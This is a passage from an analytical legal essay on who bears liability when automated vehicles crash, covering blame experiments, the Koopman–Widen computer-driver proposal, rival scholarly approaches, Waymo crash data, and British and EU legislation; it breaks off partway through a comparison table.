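The taxi in these studies failed to detect someone in front of it, but people also blame autonomous vehicles for crashes that others cause. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment by Liu, Du and Xu in which a third party caused the crash, and participants still held a self-driving car more responsible than a human-driven one. In a driving simulation by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, another car clearly caused the collision. Participants who had been driving blamed the other car, but those using the autonomous system blamed the system.

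One possible explanation is that people find it easy to imagine a machine avoiding the crash, whoever started it. That would be an informal version of last clear chance, without the requirement that the machine had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the harm. Zhang and colleagues based their predictions on a similar idea, that unusual behaviour by a machine makes people think about what it should have done instead. But they inferred these thoughts from the blame ratings and didn't measure them.

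People also blame the company behind the machine. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, gave 2,647 people a vague account of a taxi hitting another car at a busy junction. Participants blamed a self-driving taxi slightly more than a human driver (64.0 against 59.8 on a scale from 0 to 100). The gap disappeared once they had more facts, such as whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it. This suggests that evidence at a trial might reduce the difference, although the added facts sometimes included the driver's intention to crash, which is unusual in a negligence case.

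The taxi company, however, received 68.4 points of blame when the car drove itself and 34.8 when it employed a driver. An employer normally has to pay for its driver's negligence anyway, so this gap may matter more for punitive damages than for compensation. Participants also blamed the injured person more when the taxi was self-driving (26.3 against 20.9), while the judges did the opposite. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, Pöllänen and colleagues (2020) found that when a fully autonomous vehicle hit a pedestrian, 396 participants put heavy blame on the government as well as the manufacturer, and little on the person using the vehicle.

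### When a human shares the driving

The pattern can reverse when a human in the car should have intervened. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with two drivers, one in control and one monitoring. In the main scenario, the driver in control headed towards a pedestrian, the monitoring driver failed to intervene, and the pedestrian died. When one driver was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less, whichever role it had. A machine driving alone received a blame score of 75.6 out of 100, compared with 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it.

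Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases, and wanted federal rules to set the safety standard. The *Benavides* jury did put most of the fault on the driver, but its punitive award against Tesla was not lenient. The experimental effect may also be small. The gap in blame between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies, which used online volunteers, but under 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the story written as a realistic newspaper article.

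A study by Liu and Du found the opposite. Participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human in a partly automated car, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. But the wording of the crash descriptions may explain this result. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) note in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that the descriptions attributed the machine's error to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". Participants may have excused the human more readily because most drivers have been inattentive at some point, while a malfunction suggests a broken product.

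### From vignettes to verdicts

Vignettes can isolate the effect of a machine driving, which real verdicts cannot do because no two crashes are the same. Vignettes are much worse at predicting how much fault a jury would assign. In the three British experiments, participants had 30 seconds to read each part of a scenario and answered a single question about blame. Jurors hear days of evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and must reach a verdict together. None of these experiments tested whether discussion corrects a first reaction or strengthens it.

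The judges' study is closer to a real trial, because it used real judges and asked them to apply their own states' rules on fault. But the judges had no expert evidence on whether the company could have made its sensors less vulnerable to glare, which would probably be the main dispute at trial. Most claims also settle, so the experiments may be more useful to lawyers estimating what a jury might do than to anyone forecasting actual verdicts.

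### Bias or a reasonable expectation

Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret their results as bias, and warn that excessive liability could delay a technology that saves lives. They list several possible causes, including a preference for natural things over artificial ones and a tendency to lose faith faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. They also accept that judges may be right to hold machines to a higher standard, and suggest that judges who do so explain why in their written opinions.

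Bias is the better explanation for the difference in damages. The two men in the crosswalk had identical injuries, and compensation is supposed to match the loss. Judges may have imagined a faster impact, or wanted to punish the company for using a machine, but neither reason would justify a larger award for pain and suffering.

The difference in fault is easier to defend. A driver dazzled for an instant may have done nothing wrong, but if a sensor misreads a reflection as an empty road, the developer could have tested for that weakness and corrected it in every car. The similar accident rates do not rule this out. If self-driving cars never get drunk or distracted but still crash as often as people do, they must make other mistakes more often, and errors caused by glare could be among them. But the vignette gave no information about whether the developer could have discovered the problem,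 so judges who assumed that it was discoverable went beyond the evidence.

The 2023 experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that people's expectations depend on the task. In the first experiment, 206 participants blamed the machine more than the human driver in five of six scenarios. They blamed the human driver more in the sixth, where pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus. The researchers suspected that participants expected a human to realise that passengers who had just got off might cross the road.

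They tested this on another 200 people by varying the warning signs. A pedestrian at the kerb either faced the road before stepping out or faced away and stepped backwards. Two people on the pavement were either quarrelling or chatting pleasantly before one of them stepped into the road. Participants blamed the machine more when the warning signs were weak, presumably because only fast reactions could have helped, and blamed the human more when the signs were strong. The effect was small, but a general prejudice against machines would not explain it.

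Such expectations can be reasonable and still be wrong about a particular car. Uber's car had fast sensors but still did not brake in time for Elaine Herzberg. Jurors could also make the opposite mistake and assume that machines are bad at reading a street. They might then forgive Waymo's car for not slowing down earlier outside the school in Santa Monica, even though the warning signs were strong. That would excuse Waymo for a limitation it could have taken into account before sending the car past a school at drop-off time.

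## Treating the machine as a driver: the Koopman–Widen statute and its rivals

Jurors who have no standard for judging a machine may rely on their own expectations of how well machines drive. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want legislatures to give jurors the standard that already applies to human drivers. Their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2024) proposes a statute built on a legal fiction, the "computer driver". A computer driver would be negligent if it drove less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be liable for that negligence.

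Koopman (2023) stresses in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the benchmark is a reasonable driver, not an average one. The average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a machine that only matched it would often be negligent.

An injured person can already sue a manufacturer in negligence for careless design, but must show that the company's engineering was careless. Under the proposed statute, the plaintiff could instead show that the car drove carelessly. Alberhasky, a critic of a robotaxi bill quoted by Government Technology, described the gap this would fill. He said that if an automated system goes too fast or fails to brake, there is no legal entity to sue for negligence ("I can't sue a software"), and a product claim is harder to pursue. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to a House subcommittee,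 calls for product liability to be a last resort. A person hit by a car that ran a red light should not need a team of engineers to explain what was wrong with its design.

The fiction also has a constitutional purpose. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but driving software is vehicle equipment that also does the driving. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that calling it a driver would keep control over liability from shifting to the federal government. Treating the software as a driver might also help a plaintiff if Congress exempted manufacturers from claims that they should have exceeded an equipment standard, because the plaintiff's claim would concern how the car drove rather than how the manufacturer equipped it.

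### A driver with the right of way

Under the proposed statute, the jury in the opening example would ask what an attentive person would have done with plenty of room to stop and an empty road behind. Such a person would have braked, so the computer driver was negligent even though it had the right of way. The manufacturer could still argue that the pedestrian was also careless, because the proposal keeps the ordinary rules on contributory negligence and comparative fault.

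Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, discuss a harder case, modelled on a 2022 robotaxi crash. An automated car is waiting at night to turn left across oncoming traffic. Another car is approaching too fast in a turn-only lane. The automated car calculates that the other driver must slow down to turn, and starts its turn. The other driver goes straight instead. The automated car then makes an emergency stop in the oncoming lane, and the two collide.

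The speeding driver broke two rules and may well deserve most of the blame. But the software relied on that driver to obey a lane marking, even though the driver showed no sign of doing so, much as Uber's software relied on Elaine Herzberg to yield. Waiting for one car to pass would have taken a few seconds on a quiet road. Koopman and Widen also criticise the emergency stop, which left the car in the worst possible place. They want computer drivers to allow for the ways people predictably break the rules, such as speeding, rolling through stop signs, entering a junction just after the light turns red and crossing the road outside crosswalks.

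A human benchmark may sometimes be too lenient. Suppose a car's radar detects a man in fog too thick for a human to see him, and the software drives on and hits him. If "similar circumstances" means only the same fog, the computer driver did no worse than an attentive person and is not negligent. If the phrase also covers what the car detected, the computer driver was negligent, because an attentive person with that information would have braked. The second reading is better, because fog excuses a human driver only because the driver can't see the man. But a court could adopt the first, and the man would need to bring a product claim instead.

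### The ten-second handover

Many cars pass control between software and a person. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman sort driving into four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. In conventional mode the person drives, and in supervisory mode the software steers while the person watches. Koopman's definition of a computer driver covers any computer with sustained control of the steering, so it includes Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

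While the computer is steering, it owes the duty of care. In AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, Koopman explains that this duty can return to the human if the computer prompts them to take over or if they ignore warnings from the system that monitors their attention. In both cases, the person has ten seconds to regain control before the duty passes to them. During that time, they cannot be at fault as a matter of law.

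The rule is meant to keep human operators from absorbing the blame for a system's failure, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the moral crumple zone. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping also uses a ten-second period. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* cites research suggesting a buffer of 8 to 10 seconds.

Suppose a car travelling at 60 miles an hour prompts its driver to take over and then hits a cyclist, who suffers $1 million in losses and is 20% at fault. The state applies pure comparative fault and makes each defendant pay only its own share.

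| Time of the crash | Computer driver | Human driver | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds after the request | 80% | 0%, by law | $800,000 |
| 14 seconds after the request | 30% | 50% | $300,000 |

The percentages in the second row are invented, and a jury could choose others. After the ten seconds end, the human can be blamed, but only if they were careless. This requirement helps with an objection that Widen and Koopman themselves raise in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), that ten seconds may be too short if the car has put the driver in a position nobody could recover from. The driver then has no reasonable way to avoid the crash, and a jury can leave all the fault with the computer driver.

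The fixed period can also protect a driver who deserves blame, such as one who looks up after three seconds, sees the cyclist and does nothing. Widen and Koopman accept some of these cases so that a manufacturer cannot defeat the rule by arguing over each driver's reaction time. They are stricter in supervisory mode, where a person must intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know they should.

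Under the handover rule, Autopilot's shutting off just before impact would not have helped Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla would have pointed instead to the car's earlier message about the cruise control, but Autopilot was still steering and so would still have owed a duty of care. George McGee would probably have shared the fault because he did not intervene. The division of fault might have been close to the jury's, but the plaintiffs could have focused on why the car drove through a stop sign and argued less about Tesla's design choices.

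### Missouri's version

A Missouri bill came close to the central idea. According to BillTrack50, it would hold automated driving systems to the standard of a "careful and prudent person" without making them legal persons. BillSponsor's *Missouri House Bill 2069* (2026) reports that the state's House passed it on 12 March 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 2069 & 2208* defines these systems as capable of the entire driving task, so the bill would not cover a system like Autopilot. Britain has chosen a similar standard, the careful and competent driver.

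The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) urged senators to leave liability to the courts. It argues that judges can adapt the common law, that nobody has shown existing rules to be inadequate, and that legislators can fill any gaps once litigation reveals them. Dozens of states have allowed automated vehicles while leaving liability to the courts. The argument is serious because judges did adapt negligence to the ordinary car. But litigation reveals gaps only when cases reach judgment, and companies can settle the cases that would expose them, as Uber and General Motors did.

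### Abbott: negligence as a reward for safety

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, also wants to judge a machine's conduct by negligence, but for a different reason. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he argues that strict liability can discourage companies from replacing people with safer machines.

Suppose a taxi company's drivers have 100 crashes a year, each doing $100,000 of harm, and are negligent in 40 of them. The company pays $4 million. It then replaces them with automated cars that have only 60 crashes a year. If the manufacturer is strictly liable for all 60, it pays $6 million and passes the cost on in the price. The roads are safer, but the liability bill has risen by half. Abbott would therefore hold a manufacturer liable only for negligence if it proves its machine is safer than a reasonable person.

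The example exaggerates the problem, because strict product liability does not make a manufacturer pay for every crash. The car must still be defective, and one that a speeding driver rams from behind may not be. But some of the difference would remain under *Barker*, which requires the manufacturer to justify its design.

Abbott's rule would take a claim away from victims, unlike Koopman and Widen's, which would add one. He also expects the standard of care to rise, and would judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done once machines are reliably safer than people. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to a child would then be negligent if a machine would have stopped in time, even though few people could have reacted faster. This would amount to strict liability for choosing to drive. It might be fair where automated cars are cheap and available everywhere, but it would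 be hard on rural drivers who have no alternative.

### Geistfeld: testing and warnings

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld would decide most design claims by what the manufacturer did before the sale. He treats the software as one driver operating a whole fleet and judges its quality by its performance over many miles, since a single crash is weak evidence. A manufacturer that tested the system adequately and warned of the remaining risk of a crash would have met its main obligations. It would still be liable when the system malfunctioned, for example because of a programming error.

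This approach suits machine learning better than a crash-by-crash inquiry does. Retraining a system to handle one situation can make it worse in others, and juries in separate cases could demand incompatible changes. Testing the whole system captures these effects. The approach also gives the developer a definite task to do in advance and a reason to do it thoroughly.

It is hard to decide what testing is adequate. A car that never brakes for people who lack the right of way could have an excellent record overall, because few people step in front of it. Uber tested its cars for many miles on the route where Herzberg died, with software that did not account for jaywalking. Adequate testing would therefore have to cover each foreseeable kind of encounter, and plaintiffs and manufacturers would argue about which kinds those are. Warnings are also a poor answer to a pedestrian, who did not buy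 the car and never read them. Geistfeld partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to give bystanders' safety the same weight as their customers'.

### Epstein: the rules of the road

Richard Epstein, a law professor who favours simple legal rules, would decide collisions between strangers by asking who broke the rules of the road. He thinks that if better technology makes a rule obsolete, legislators should change it for everyone instead of leaving juries to revise it case by case.

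Simple rules have advantages here. Strangers on the road cannot negotiate, so each needs to know what the other will do. Automated cars record their speed and position, which makes most violations easy to prove. A jury that weighs probabilities and burdens after an injury needs experts and is prone to hindsight bias. If automated cars can safely give way to everyone outside schools, a legislature could require them to, and every developer would know the rule before writing the software.

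In the opening example, the pedestrian broke the rule by not yielding and would lose. But traffic codes also tell drivers to take due care and to choose a speed that suits the conditions. If those duties count as rules of the road, the jury still has to decide what was reasonable. Otherwise, a driver can hold speed towards a man in plain sight and owe him nothing. The judges in *Davies v. Mann* rejected that result even when the victim was a donkey. Epstein's approach works best where the rule is precise and neither side could have done much once the other broke it, and worst where the car had plenty of time to respond. It also relies on legislatures to update the rules, and they have so far moved much more slowly than the technology.

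### If the machine always makes up for others

Epstein's approach does address a problem with making machines compensate for other people's mistakes. A Hoover Institution working paper on automated vehicles argues that if careful machines are held liable when others are careless, the others have less reason to take care. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) applies the same reasoning to human drivers, who may become less cautious around an automated car because they expect it to adapt to aggressive driving.

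Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver can save 10 cents' worth of time by cutting in front of an automated car. Doing so carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision that would cost the driver $20,000, so the expected loss is 20 cents.

| Who bears the driver's loss | Expected cost to the driver | Does cutting in pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver bears all of it | 20 cents | No |
| The manufacturer bears all of it | 0 | Yes |
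| Comparative fault, 70% on the driver | 14 cents | No |
| Comparative fault, 40% on the driver | 8 cents | Yes |

Comparative fault therefore preserves much of the incentive if juries assign the careless driver a large enough share of the fault. The full version of last clear chance would remove it, because the driver would recover everything. Negligence also protects the incentive, because the manufacturer owes nothing if the automated car drove as carefully as an attentive person would, and the driver is then back in the first row. The incentive disappears only if courts make manufacturers pay for collisions that their cars could not reasonably have avoided.

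Pedestrians need less financial discouragement, since hardly anyone would risk a broken leg to collect damages. They may still step out more readily in front of a car they trust to stop, but withholding compensation from the injured would do little to prevent this, because they are relying on the car's braking.

### Average safety and the single crash

The most popular defence of automated cars is that they crash less often than people, and the evidence for this has improved. In 2023 Koopman told Congress that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving was safer. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) have since compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They did the study, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers.

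Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the government, while people often do not report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident account and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude motorways. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

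Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded that people should judge the technology by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by isolated incidents, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for a regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis. But as Koopman and Widen write, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and a court deciding a negligence claim has to consider whether this car should have braked for this person.

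Hand's formula leads to the same conclusion. At Waymo's rate, a fleet has 128 crashes in 100 million miles, compared with 406 for human drivers. Suppose that 10 of the 128 happen because the software holds its speed whenever it has the right of way, and that a cheap change would prevent them without causing others. Fixing the flaw would improve the fleet's record from 68% fewer crashes than human drivers to 71% fewer. The comparison with human drivers justifies having the fleet on the road, but it gives no reason to keep the flaw, because the fleet would still avoid the other 278 crashes after the change.

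An overall crash rate can also conceal the risk to particular groups of people. One of Waymo's 64 crashes involved hitting a pedestrian, which is statistically compatible with a pedestrian crash rate anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. Three involved cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, though the number is too small to mean much. No one died, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so a fleet that was no safer would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of the same result. A jury could therefore learn little from the study about how the cars respond to someone stepping off a kerb.

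The human benchmark is also lower than the one in negligence law because, as Teoh and colleagues point out, it includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. It also includes older cars, and Koopman and Widen warn that part of an automated fleet's advantage may come from features such as automatic emergency braking, which human-driven cars can also have.

Fleet data can help show in a negligence trial whether the disputed precaution would cause more harm than it prevents, as in the earlier motorcycle example. Waymo's overall record might also persuade a jury that the company takes safety seriously, which could matter for punitive damages.

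A manufacturer with a good record also benefits without any special defence, because it faces fewer claims. The Reason Foundation cites research by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. If each claim cost the same, Waymo would pay about a twelfth as much per mile as human drivers. The saving would be smaller if courts awarded more against machines for identical injuries, as judges did in the crosswalk experiment.

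## Legislation in Britain and the European Union

Britain also compares automated cars with a careful human driver, as Koopman and Widen propose for their computer driver, but mainly to decide which cars may use the road. If one of those cars injures someone, a separate statute requires an insurer to pay, usually even if no one was careless. The European Union has instead reformed the rules on claims against manufacturers of defective products.

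### The careful and competent driver

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. To judge safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall.

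Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to meet the test. This would usually be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If nobody in the vehicle needs to be able to take over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey.

A person in the car who could take over is the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence through the way it drives, such as when it runs a red light. The immunity ends if the car prompts them to take control and they do not do so within the allotted time. Even then, they keep it if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The time must be long enough for a person to prepare and take over, but Parliament did not set a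 specific length.

The immunity covers civil penalty charges as well as criminal offences, but it has no effect on compensation. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or users who tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. It would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, because a car does not count as travelling autonomously while someone is monitoring it in order to intervene.

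### The draft safety principles

In June 2026 ministers published ten draft principles in the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The ministers propose a standard "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers, although Parliament allowed for a higher one. They argue that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would go beyond a planned UN regulation on automated driving and delay cars that could prevent crashes. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered equivalence unambitious, given what the vehicles can do.

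Respondents also gave detecting hazards sooner as an example of driving above the proposed standard. This matters for the man in fog, described earlier, whom only the car's radar can detect. The third draft principle should help him, because it calls for cars to predict and detect hazards and respond in good time.

The draft contains no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because Britain has too few driverless cars to produce the data. Assessors would look at how a car behaves, so a car that never braked for people without priority should fail, however good its overall record. Under the sixth principle, cars should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so fewer collisions between cars could not make up for more injured pedestrians.

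Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version of the statement, and the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect. It was still a draft in early December 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology trade body, supports it as a foundation for regulation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that MPs had recently debated automated vehicle safety. The provisions on authorisation and on the user's immunity were not in force in June. According to the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, ministers planned to have the remaining regulations ready by the second half of 2027.

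### When safety and legality conflict

A vehicle has to pass separate tests of safety and legality. The tests overlap because an infraction is anything that would be an offence if a person were driving, and careless driving is an offence in Britain. The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. If the car in the opening example held its speed towards a man in plain sight, it would probably commit an infraction, despite having priority and staying under the speed limit.

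The first draft principle goes further than the legality test because it covers the Highway Code as well as traffic law. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) distinguishes the Code's "must" rules, which restate legal duties, from its "should" rules, which describe good driving. Breaking a "should" rule is not in itself an offence, but a developer would still have to take these rules into account.

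Rule compliance conflicts with avoiding harm only when a specific rule forbids the safer act. In Britain, the regulations on road markings let a driver cross double white lines if this is safe and necessary to avoid an accident, so there is no conflict when a child runs out beside a solid line. A developer whose car stayed in its lane and hit the child could not use the line as an excuse.

Zhang and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an ambulance is stuck in traffic. Human drivers might illegally mount the kerb to let it through, while a car that strictly follows traffic law stays where it is and blocks the road.

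Neither the Act nor the draft principles set an order of priority between safety and legality. The draft lists obeying traffic law first, minimising harm sixth and responding safely to the emergency services eighth, but ministers have not said that this order reflects priority. They could authorise a car that occasionally mounts an empty kerb to let an ambulance pass, because the risk of an infraction only has to be acceptably low.

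The developer could still be sanctioned afterwards under the 2024 Act. A single infraction is a ground for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, and can lead to a financial penalty. The transport secretary does not have to act on an infraction, and the developer can appeal against an unreasonable decision.

A company might also want to argue that a human driver would have had a defence of necessity. In English law that defence depends partly on what the driver believed, but officials deciding whether a car committed an infraction must assume that nothing can be proved about the hypothetical driver's state of mind. A car that broke a rule to save a life might therefore commit an infraction where a human would be acquitted. This gives developers a reason to make cars obey traffic rules, much like the American rule that protects a driver who stays in lane. Ministers could weaken this incentive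 by stating in the final principles when a car should depart from a traffic rule, as D'Amato and colleagues do in their four conditions.

### The driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 gives engineers some of the numbers they need to test automated lane-keeping systems against a careful driver. These systems steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation includes a model of an attentive driver who responds when another vehicle cuts in. If this driver could have avoided a collision, the system should avoid it too.

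The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk once the other vehicle visibly begins to move over, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration, about 7.6 m/s². In Waymo's model, the driver's response time instead varies with how quickly the danger becomes clear.

Applying this model to a pedestrian shows how much the choice of driver matters, although regulators did not design it for that purpose. At 30 miles an hour, the modelled driver needs about 31 metres to stop, while an automated car with the same brakes that reacts in half a second needs about 22.5 metres. If a man steps out 25 metres ahead, the modelled driver hits him at about 22 miles an hour, but the automated car can stop in time. Under a standard based only on the modelled driver, an automated car that hit him at 20 miles an hour would pass, although it could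 have avoided him.

Some regulators are considering a more skilled driver as the standard. According to the UK Government, the Dutch vehicle authority is working on an assessment of lane-keeping systems that compares them with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

### The insurer pays first

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) governs compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the resulting injuries, even if the vehicle was only a partial cause. The victim does not have to prove that the car drove badly or had a defect. The Act took effect in April 2021 but covers only vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The authorisation scheme will replace the list.

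Parliament wanted to settle liability before driverless cars arrived. Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that ordinary British road claims depend on finding a negligent driver, and a driverless car has no driver. Like Koopman, he thinks a claim against the manufacturer is a poor substitute, since most road claims are too small to justify the cost of experts.

Morgan objects that the Act favours some victims over others according to the technology that hurt them. If a human driver hits a pedestrian without being at fault, the pedestrian recovers nothing, while someone hit by an automated car in the same way may be able to claim. The difference is smaller than it sounds because British courts already hold drivers to a high standard, requiring even learners to drive as well as an experienced driver.

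How far the Act departs from fault depends on the meaning of "caused". McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, gives the example of an automated car that stops unexpectedly. The car behind stops too, and a third car hits the second. If causation includes an element of fault, a court must decide whether the first car had a good reason to stop. If it does not, the first car's insurer may have to pay even if stopping was the right thing to do.

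The victim's own carelessness reduces the award. To calculate the reduction, a court must imagine the victim suing someone other than the insurer, while treating the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. It then applies the ordinary British rule, which reduces damages by whatever is just and equitable given the victim's share of responsibility. This works well enough when the car drove badly, but if it drove perfectly, the court has to weigh the victim's real carelessness against a fault that exists only by statute.

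Insurers and some claimants' lawyers wanted guidance on both points. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the later Act, thought the provisions "good enough for now" and preferred to wait for experience with real vehicles. As a result, early victims may have to pay for the litigation that clarifies the law.

After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, including the manufacturer. Morgan sees this as the most valuable part of the scheme, because an insurer can combine many claims and afford experts that an injured pedestrian cannot. But the insurer has to prove negligence or a defect, and Britain's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not clearly cover software sent to a car over the air.

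The manufacturer's compliance with its rules therefore matters mainly in this second dispute, between companies. Official authorisation could help the manufacturer there. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip that broke, the High Court treated a regulator's approval as potentially powerful evidence of adequate safety, but not as an automatic defence. The insurer could reply that the transport secretary had approved the car in general without ever considering the situation in which it failed.

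### The European Union's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It treats software as a product, whether it runs in a car or on a remote server, so the developer of an AI system can be liable as a manufacturer even without being careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive will apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so a car sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules.

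A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use
- its ability to go on learning after sale
- the relevant safety requirements and any recall
- for a product meant to prevent harm, its failure to do so.

A later update that makes the product safer does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This gives manufacturers some protection, since an expert can always suggest more code that would have made the product safer. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit it.

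The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. If the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. If the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but may find this difficult when its own test results show the breach.

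A manufacturer that meets every safety requirement does not gain a matching presumption that its product is safe. Courts consider compliance as evidence of safety alongside other circumstances, and the victim can still prove that people were entitled to expect a safer product. Compliance is a complete defence only if it caused the defect, meaning that the manufacturer could not legally have made the product without the defect.

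| What the evidence shows | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The product breached a safety requirement meant to prevent this harm | The court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer must rebut it |
| The product met every requirement, and a safer design was legal | The victim must prove a defect, with compliance as evidence against it |
| The law required the feature that made the product defective | The manufacturer has a complete defence if it proves this |

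Suppose a regulation requires an automated car to brake for pedestrians who are already in the road. A car that fails to do so is presumed defective if it hits one. If a car meets the requirement but brakes only for people in the road, an injured child's lawyer could still argue that it should have slowed down outside a school. The manufacturer's defence that it was complying with the law would fail, because no law stopped it from adding that precaution. The defence would succeed if a regulation forbade automated cars to cross a solid line under any circumstances and the only complaint was that the car had not swerved across one.

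This resembles the American treatment of compliance as evidence. The advantage to victims may extend to traffic offences. Zhang and colleagues note that international regulators already expect automated cars to comply with local traffic rules. If that expectation is a binding condition of a car's approval, a lawyer could argue that running a red light breaches a product safety requirement and triggers the presumption.

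People harmed by a car that obeyed the law get other help in proving a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, they may only need to show that a defect is likely.

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage, but it may not reduce the manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party was also at fault. In a case like *Benavides*, bystanders who proved that the car was defective could therefore recover full compensation from the manufacturer, even if the driver deserved two-thirds of the blame. The manufacturer would then have to pursue the driver for his share.

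### The withdrawn directive and national laws

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under it, if a defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the harm, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

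Manufacturers of AI products remain strictly liable for the harm that the new product directive covers, so the withdrawal matters most for other claims. A business that loses money because an AI agent placed the wrong order cannot claim under the product directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes purely financial loss. Someone injured because a company carelessly used a sound AI system also has to rely on national law, which differs between countries.

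Member states must pass national legislation to implement the product directive by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot contradict a statute that clearly conflicts with it.

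### One crash under both systems

A driverless car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, within the limit, when a man looking at his phone steps off the kerb without priority. The car hits him, causing him a loss of 1 million pounds or euros. In the first version, the car has ample room to stop but holds its speed. In the second, he steps out without warning, too close for any car to stop. Suppose a court finds him 40% responsible in the first version.

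| Claim | The car had room to stop | No car could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: the man against the insurer | £600,000 | A reduced award, or nothing if "caused" implies fault |
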